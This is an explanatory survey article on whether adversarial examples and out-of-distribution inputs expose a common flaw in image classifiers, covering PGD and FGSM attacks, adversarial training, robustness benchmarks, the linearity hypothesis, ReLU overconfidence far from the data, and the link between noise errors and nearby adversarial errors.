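# Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs: do they expose the same flaw in machine learning models?

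## What are adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs, and what would it mean for them to expose one flaw?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model err, without changing the correct answer. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a different distribution than the model's training data, such as a picture of an object that appeared in none of the training pictures. Models often err on both, often with high confidence. If the two failures expose the same flaw, a fix or warning system built for one might also work for the other.

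Most of the research is on image classifiers, which take pixel values as input and output a score for each class on a fixed list. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The running example will be one such photograph, of a cat on a sofa, which a trained classifier labels "cat".

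### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In one demonstration, the network classified as "ostrich" the altered versions of a column of different photographs.

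Random noise has no comparable effect. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on the other half of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

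*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition today. For an image x with correct class c\*, a perturbation δ succeeds if the class with the highest probability for x + δ is not c\*, and if ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is given. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, while the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so every value in the cat photograph may go up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

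The perturbation budget is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, and it only works when it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey. Every classifier would fail on the grey picture, and we would learn nothing about any of them from the failure.

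Lecture notes from MIT give a simple way to see how an attack works. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, takes these steps under an L∞ budget:

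1. Add a small random change, within the budget, to the cat photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 numbers, this tells whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: return any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep all numbers within the valid range for a pixel.
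5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times. If the classifier now labels the picture "dog", the search has succeeded.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, α for the step size and Π for the projection in step 4. The strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

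The best-known defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial versions of the training images against the current weights at each update, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where the inner step finds the worst permitted change δ for each image and the outer step finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss under those changes. The results depend heavily on the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on these images after ordinary training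 and 87.3% after adversarial training.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Even one photograph has far too many possible perturbations to try them all, so researchers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they ran. Because a weak attack can miss perturbations that would cause an error, this figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps, all at the same budget.

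Models have often been much less robust than reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no manual tuning, and re-tested more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack for its scores. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 98 models listed there for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered test images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Under attack, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28%, so it fails on at least 24.7% of the test images when an attacker can alter them.

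### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

The phrase "out-of-distribution" covers situations that call for different responses from a classifier. The table illustrates each with the cat photograph and includes the adversarial version for comparison.

| Kind of input | What happens to the cat photograph | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | PGD shifts each colour value by at most 8 steps | "cat" |
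| Corrupted image | Noise, blur or fog degrades it | "cat" |
| Natural distribution shift | Another photographer takes the same cat with a different camera, by lamplight | "cat" |
| Object of an unseen class | A fish takes the cat's place | No class on the list; low confidence or a warning |
| Meaningless input | Random static fills the frame | No class on the list; low confidence or a warning |

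Researchers can measure how often a classifier labels the foggy cat correctly, because it is still a cat. Every label on the list is wrong for the fish and the static, so the test is whether the system withholds a label. This is often the job of an OOD detector, a score or separate model that flags inputs as unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both problems, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and changes in appearance covariate shift. They classify adversarial examples as the kind of covariate shift that stays closest to the training data. That puts the adversarial cat closer to the foggy cat than to the fish, so it is a little odd that so many studies compare adversarial examples with unseen classes.

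An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause an error. In an example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs will probably manage colour photographs too. But it can't label a fish correctly if its training data contained none. An outlier, by contrast, is a single input that is very unlikely under the training distribution, whether or not it belongs to a known class. A photograph of a hairless cat in a knitted hat could be an outlier even if it came from the same source as the training photographs.

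The boundaries between these kinds of input are not sharp. With enough noise, a corrupted picture of a cat becomes static. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's label while leaving the object recognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses this attack by requiring a change of at least a certain size while the model keeps its original, correct label. At the largest size tested on CIFAR-10, five volunteers recognised only 8% of the images, while the model still gave all of them their original label with nearly 100% confidence. Five people are a very small sample, but a second, independently trained network also got only 48.5% right.

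### Confidence, and why static should not get any

The confidence figures in this literature usually come from the softmax function, which converts a classifier's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If zᵢ is the score for class i, the softmax probability of that class is e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, if the scores for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0, the classifier predicts "cat" with about 67% confidence.

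The formula doesn't compare the input with the training data. It divides 100% among the listed classes, with no share for "none of these", so all of the fish's probability goes to cats, frogs and trucks. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the three scores above by five keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence in "cat" from 67% to over 99%. A high value therefore means one score is much larger than the others, and that difference may be meaningless for an input far from anything in training.

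Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier shown random noise should spread its probability almost evenly across the classes, which with ten classes means about 10% each. A much higher probability for any class is a false positive, and a person or program that relies on confidence to decide whether to accept a label would accept one for an object that isn't there. They gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever it assigned any class more than 50%. The network erred on 93.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 84.4%, and it labeled about half of the false positives as frogs.

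Extreme confidence can also hide adversarial weakness. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly one, the gradient that PGD follows shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein found a defended network where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's scores by a constant let PGD work again and gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. This rescaling changes none of the network's decisions.

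### Three readings of "the same flaw"

The claim that adversarial and OOD inputs expose one flaw can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

On the identity reading, adversarial examples are a kind of OOD input. In a weak sense this is true by definition, since cameras do not produce the images that PGD does, and the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues classifies both as distribution shifts. A stronger, testable version claims that the adversarial cat is unfamiliar to the network in roughly the way the fish is. If so, a detector built to catch unfamiliar inputs should flag the adversarial cat too, even without learning from any adversarial examples. Whether it does may depend on the detector. In Borji's tests, a detector based on the network's internal activations flagged 98% of PGD images, while one based on softmax confidence flagged none.

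On the common-cause reading, the two kinds of input differ, but one property of trained models makes them fail on both. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks respond to their inputs too linearly. Salvatore and colleagues propose that the set of images a network confidently classifies as "cat" is vastly larger than the set people would call cats, so it includes many images of static and also comes very close to any photograph of a dog. If a proposal of this kind is right, the same mechanism should produce both failures, and models with less of the property should do better on both. A correlation between the two failures would not be enough to establish a common cause, because a better model may improve on each for unrelated reasons.

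Under the transfer reading, reducing one failure should reduce the other. Adversarial training should then help with the foggy cat or lower the model's confidence on the fish, and training on noisy images should raise accuracy on adversarial examples. Karunanayake and colleagues call handling both problems at once "unified robustness". They argue for such methods partly because one defence is easier to build and maintain than two.

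Even if the two failures share a cause, a treatment for one might not fix the other. Adversarial training corrects a model's responses only within a small distance of each training image, and a picture of a fish lies far outside that distance, so the training could work there without removing the shared cause. A treatment that fixed both failures would not prove that they share a cause either. Any of the three readings could also hold for corrupted images but fail for meaningless ones, so it matters which kind of unfamiliar input an experiment used.

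Another claim is that adversarial examples help people understand how models work inside. Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues (2018) made an early explicit case for this in *Why the Failure?*. They had in mind military decision-makers, who must be able to justify their decisions and whose systems an adversary may try to fool. The claim is intuitive, since an account of how a classifier recognises cats should explain why changing each pixel by 3% makes it label a cat as a dog. This claim could be true even if adversarial examples had no connection with out-of-distribution inputs.

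## Does linear extrapolation explain errors both near the training data and far from it?

The oldest proposal for a common cause, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that both failures occur because models respond too linearly to their inputs. A linear score changes at a constant rate in any given direction, however far the input moves. Many small coordinated changes to a photograph can therefore add up to a large change in the score, and the score keeps growing as the input moves far from every photograph. The claim about distant inputs is now a theorem for one common family of networks, but the claim about nearby inputs is only partly right.

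### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values in a photograph by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "cat". An attacker who can change each value by at most ε lowers the total the most by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative one. All 3,072 changes lower the total, which falls by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

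If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose each sign at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be only √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. If the photograph starts with a score of 0.5, or 62% confidence in "cat", the coordinated change lowers the confidence to 39%, while the random one barely affects it.

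With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. This would explain why random noise does much less damage than a chosen perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers make neural networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If a network is close to linear around an image, its gradient there serves as the weights would in a linear model, and FGSM is the best possible attack.

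The main evidence for the linear explanation was the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM changed each pixel by at most 0.25 and made softmax regression, a purely linear classifier, misclassify 99.9% of the digits. It also made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify most of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

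Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. When softmax regression also misclassified adversarial examples made for the maxout network, it assigned the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. They inferred that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that works on one often works on another.

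### The same argument for meaningless inputs

A linear score depends on how large the input is and how well it lines up with the weights. An adversarial perturbation can change the score a lot despite being small, because it is perfectly aligned with the weights. Random static has almost no alignment, so it has to be large to have the same effect. In the cat-and-dog example, static with a standard deviation of 1 per colour value typically gives a score of about 0.55 towards either cat or dog. If the static is ten times stronger, the typical score is 5.5, which is more than 99% confidence in one of the two animals.

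Goodfellow and colleagues called inputs that belong to no class "rubbish class examples". They gave several digit classifiers the test that their CIFAR-10 network had failed, this time with 10,000 images of Gaussian static. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%, so the problem doesn't require a deep network. The RBF network made no errors.

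A camera could not produce the static in this test. The static's values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1. This makes it a good test of extrapolation but a poor guide to how often a classifier would fail on static in practice.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already shown that meaningless inputs can be valid images. They used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce "fooling images", which people cannot recognise but which networks assign to a class with 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such elaborate searches may be unnecessary. From a starting image of static, a single gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class raised that class's probability above 50% in 75.3% of attempts on average. Because 50% is a much lower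 threshold than 99.99%, the results are not directly comparable.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" links the two failures most directly in a test that moved a single picture of a 4 along its FGSM direction. The class scores changed in nearly straight lines. The network classified the picture correctly only in a narrow range around the original. Beyond that range it settled on a wrong answer, and its scores became more extreme as the picture turned into something meaningless. At least in this test, the same nearly linear change in scores produced both the adversarial examples and the extreme scores on meaningless inputs.

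The RBF network avoids both kinds of confident error. It still misclassified 55.4% of digits altered with FGSM, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, it generalises poorly because its units respond only to inputs close to particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper versions, but every one that resisted perturbations well enough had a high error rate even on its training data.

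### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the argument about distant inputs into a theorem. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The proof has four steps:

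1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region the same units are active, so every class score is a linear function plus a constant.
2. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and enter it again later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good.
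3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax converts this growing margin into a confidence that approaches 100%.

The mild condition is that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in a region. Identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. The margin still grows without limit, so the network reaches the same confidence farther out.

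Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for RBF networks. In these networks, the score of class k is a sum of terms αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training point xₗ, where αₖₗ is a learned weight. Every term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the training points, so the scores of all K classes approach zero and the confidence falls towards 1/K.

The theorem doesn't specify how far an input must go before the network becomes linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) suggests that the distance may be short. In its experiments, simple ReLU networks became linear along directions from the origin almost immediately outside the range of their training data.

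Other architectures may behave differently. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that the output of an infinitely wide network with at least one layer normalisation stays bounded however far the input moves. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations for each input and is standard in many current networks. Experiments on networks of ordinary size supported the result. Bounded scores keep the confidence below 100%, but do not necessarily bring it down to 1/K. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth unit such as the GELU is not enough to stop the growth. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELUs still diverged in both directions along a line, although a single GELU flattens out on one side.

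Another approach is to change how a ReLU network computes its confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights. In two-class problems, confidence far from the training data then approaches a limit below 100%, though *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that such networks can still be overconfident. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combination loses confidence as an input moves away from the training data. These guarantees apply to distant inputs and do not cover small changes, such as altering the colour values of a cat photograph by 3%.

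### Images cannot go infinitely far

Pixel values have a maximum, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely, and the theorem's guarantee of failure doesn't strictly apply to them. To see what happens in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a growing number until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images, so the range limit didn't protect it.

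To reduce such errors, they trained networks to be uncertain about noise. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary labelled images and half of noise, made from random pixel values or from training images with their pixels shuffled, and then smoothed. In the simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), the training lowers the network's highest class probability on the noise. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) first uses PGD to find a nearby noise image on which the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence there. In symbols, it minimises

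(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ E[max over u of maxₖ log pₖ(u)],

where the first term is the usual loss on labelled images, pₖ(u) is the probability of class k, and u may differ from the noise image by up to 0.3 in any pixel value. The method resembles adversarial training, but the search starts from noise instead of from photographs.

The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. Their error rates on ordinary test images were almost the same, between 8.4% and 8.9%.

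| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by PGD to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
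| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

CEDA solved the problem for noise but not for noise that an attacker had altered. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a maxout network. They trained it to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but one gradient step from that noise still fooled it. ACET solved the problem for both kinds of noise but made almost no difference on three of the four sets of real pictures from outside CIFAR-10, so lower confidence on noise evidently doesn't carry over to photographs of unfamiliar objects.

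The fall from 100% to 63.3% on adversarial examples looks more promising, because ACET's training included none. Hein and colleagues had hoped for some effect but were partly surprised, because adversarial examples lie close to real photographs and the extra training used inputs far from those photographs.

But the lower confidence didn't help much in detecting adversarial examples. Suppose we pick one ordinary CIFAR-10 image and one adversarial example at random, and guess that the one the network is less confident about is adversarial. With ordinary training this guess was right 3.4% of the time, and with ACET 51.2%, about as good as tossing a coin. The result was better for networks trained on house numbers (77.8%) and worse for CIFAR-100 (26.7%). These figures don't measure how often the networks chose the right label.

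The first column of the table is also a problem for the linear account. If confidence rose with distance from the training data, the ordinary network should have been more confident on house numbers and classrooms than on its own test images. It was less confident, averaging 74% to 80%, as networks are on many shifted inputs. That is still far too high for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes, but the drop shows that scaling an image outwards is a poor model of replacing its subject with a different one.

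### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the linear explanation fails even for linear classifiers. They first disputed the claim that more input values make a classifier more vulnerable. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the shift in score caused by a perturbation grows with the number of input values, but so does the original score, so the ratio between them stays constant. To check this, they enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. The number of pixels grew more than fiftyfold, but the change per pixel needed to fool the classifier stayed about the same.

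Later evidence suggests that this objection doesn't apply to neural networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard network designs before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This sum corresponds to |w₁| + |w₂| + … in the linear example.

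In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) then attacked 192 trained networks on three image collections, each reduced to four sizes. Larger versions of the same pictures consistently needed smaller changes per pixel. Fooling an adversarially trained network on 90% of its seed photographs, for example, took a root-mean-square change of up to 1.0% of the pixel range at 128 by 128 pixels, but only 0.66% at 400 by 400. They left open whether the cause lies in the geometry and the data or in the design of the networks. Tanay and Griffin's result may differ partly because their enlarged digits contained no new detail.

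Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can have no adversarial examples, and this objection is harder to answer. They constructed two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. In both, the left half was random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to grey and then towards white, and people would agree that the resulting picture has changed class.

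Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies to this classifier. If we convert its score into a probability and multiply an image with a light grey right half by 100, the classifier becomes almost certain that the image belongs to the white class. Even the simplest linear model can therefore be extremely confident far from the training data without being vulnerable to adversarial examples. Linearity is enough to cause this overconfidence when inputs have no upper limit, but it is not enough to cause adversarial examples.

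Tanay and Griffin proposed that the explanation also needs a tilted decision boundary. If the training images hardly vary in some direction, a classifier can put a large weight on that direction with almost no effect on its accuracy. In one calculation, the variance of the images was a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 10% to 90% of a right angle, changed the labels of only 0.2% of the images. It also brought the boundary very close to all of them, so a tiny step in the right direction would move any image across it.

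They produced this effect by replacing 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise. A linear classifier that was allowed some errors on the training data kept sensible weights and had only very weak adversarial examples. A second linear classifier, which they forced to fit every image, tilted by 97% of a right angle and could be fooled by barely visible, noise-like changes of the kind that fool deep networks. The formula for the shift holds for both, but it takes the weights as given, and the vulnerability depends on which weights training produces.

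### How linear are networks near an image?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Their algorithm, EXACTLINE, finds every point on a straight line between two images where a ReLU network passes from one linear region to another. If the linear explanation were exactly true, there would be no such points between an image and its FGSM version, but they found many. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two image collections, lines in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as random lines of the same length, so these networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

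Counting linear regions can exaggerate non-linearity, because a bend too slight to matter counts as much as a sharp one. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) proposes measuring how far the function deviates from a straight line instead. Sotoudeh and Thakur had anticipated part of this problem and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, so the slope was not close to constant. This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary networks are nearly linear over the distance an attack covers. FGSM had still fooled the networks on these lines, so the gradient at the original image was good enough to find a harmful direction even though it poorly predicted the network's behavior along the way.

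Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones for the same change in input. By this measure the robust networks were more linear, whereas we would expect them to be less linear if too much linearity caused adversarial examples. The cat-and-dog classifier suggests that vulnerability depends instead on how steep the function is compared with the lead of the correct class. With weights of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the classifier would be just as linear, but the same attack would shift its score by only 0.096. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* supports this view, reporting a close match between networks' average gradient size and their vulnerability.

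In robust networks, the linear approximation works well over the distance an adversarial attack covers. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) tracked the gradients of adversarially trained networks from each test image to the edge of the usual perturbation budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. It changed more in adversarial directions, but the class scores still stayed close to the linear prediction from the original image's gradient. Melamed and colleagues used this near-linearity to choose which wrong class to target, and their attack matched or slightly exceeded AutoAttack's success rate while running about five times faster on ImageNet. The near-linearity may not hold for ordinary networks, which they did not measure.

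Even untrained networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most two-layer networks with random weights are mostly linear over large regions, so one step along the gradient is enough to change their answer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. Therefore, neither overfitting nor misleading patterns in the training images can be the only source of adversarial vulnerability.

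The linear account still explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, and why a single gradient is often enough to find them. Error rates on images with Gaussian noise are also consistent with a decision boundary that is nearly flat close to each image. But the account doesn't explain why training leaves networks so sensitive to changes in directions where photographs hardly vary, and it predicts the wrong trend in confidence for pictures of unfamiliar objects. It works best as a shared explanation for errors on adversarial examples and noisy images, and there is little evidence that it also explains errors on unfamiliar objects.

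## Do errors on noisy images already imply adversarial examples?

Few researchers are surprised that image classifiers mislabel noisy pictures that people find easy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples are no more surprising. If a network mislabels even 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, and its decision boundary is nearly flat, the boundary must pass very close to the original photograph. This argument is exact for linear classifiers and roughly right for the networks they tested. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier, but it applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original.

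### One set of errors, measured in two ways

Ford and colleagues define the error set E as every image the classifier gets wrong, and they assume that noise doesn't change an image's correct label. Corruption robustness is then the probability that a noisy image falls outside E, which depends on how much of the space around the original image the errors fill. Adversarial robustness is the probability that an ordinary image lies more than ε from the nearest error.

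This definition limits the argument to inputs that have a correct label, so the argument can connect adversarial examples with corrupted images, but not with unseen classes or static.

### Why a 1% error rate puts an error close by

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n colour values in the cat photograph x₀. If the classifier is linear, its boundary is flat and E is the half-space on its far side. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the picture across it. That component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, regardless of n.

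If the boundary lies at distance d, the error rate μ is the probability that this variable exceeds d. That probability is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d(x₀, E) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 colour steps, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away in L2 distance. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would move each colour value by about one step out of 255.

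The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Every extra colour value adds to the length of the noise, but almost all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. With three values, a typical noisy point would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. With 3,072, the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the photograph. Most of that surface is near the sphere's equator, so a plane that cuts off 1% of it has to pass close to the photograph at the centre.

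The formula also shows how accurate a classifier must be in noise for its nearest errors to be far away. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48. Even in very heavy noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away. In ImageNet's larger photographs, people can barely see some changes of that length.

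### How closely real networks follow the formula

The boundary of a neural network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still works. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on noisy images) and two ImageNet networks, one of them trained on noisy images. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, because its errors were somewhat farther away than its accuracy in noise would suggest.

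When noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 was added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, PGD found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. One flat slice passed through the original, a noise error and PGD's poodle error, and in it the two errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. Some other slices were less regular, including one through two noise errors in which the boundary didn't come near the original.

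The formula requires only that the boundary where two class scores are equal be roughly flat. The scores themselves don't have to change at a constant rate, so these results are consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the gradients of ordinary networks change a lot between an image and its adversarial version.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured that flatness directly on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest error at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and stayed small in all 50 directions. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

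However, the boundary was clearly curved in ordinary networks and flatter in adversarially trained ones. It also curved more in adversarial directions than in random ones. Noise moves an image in random directions, which may be why a formula that assumes a flat boundary predicts the effects of noise fairly well.

### A bound for any classifier, but only around noisy images

Ford and colleagues' second result doesn't assume a flat boundary. It relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how much a set grows when we extend it by a distance ε in every direction. In the plane, a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. Under a Gaussian distribution, half-spaces play the role of the circle: among all sets with the same probability, they gain the least when extended. If noisy copies x of a photograph fall in the error set E with probability μ, then

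P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For error rates below one half, this is the largest possible median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The linear case gives the same expression. If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy cat images at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, regardless of how the classifier works.

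The inequality doesn't limit how far the clean photograph can be from the nearest error. Suppose a classifier labels every picture within a distance of 5.7 from the original correctly and every picture beyond that wrongly. About 1% of the noisy copies lie that far out. Almost all the others are close to an error, as the inequality requires, but the original is 5.7 away from one. We know only from measurements that real networks don't behave like this. The inference from errors on noisy images to errors near clean ones depends on the networks' error boundaries being nearly flat.

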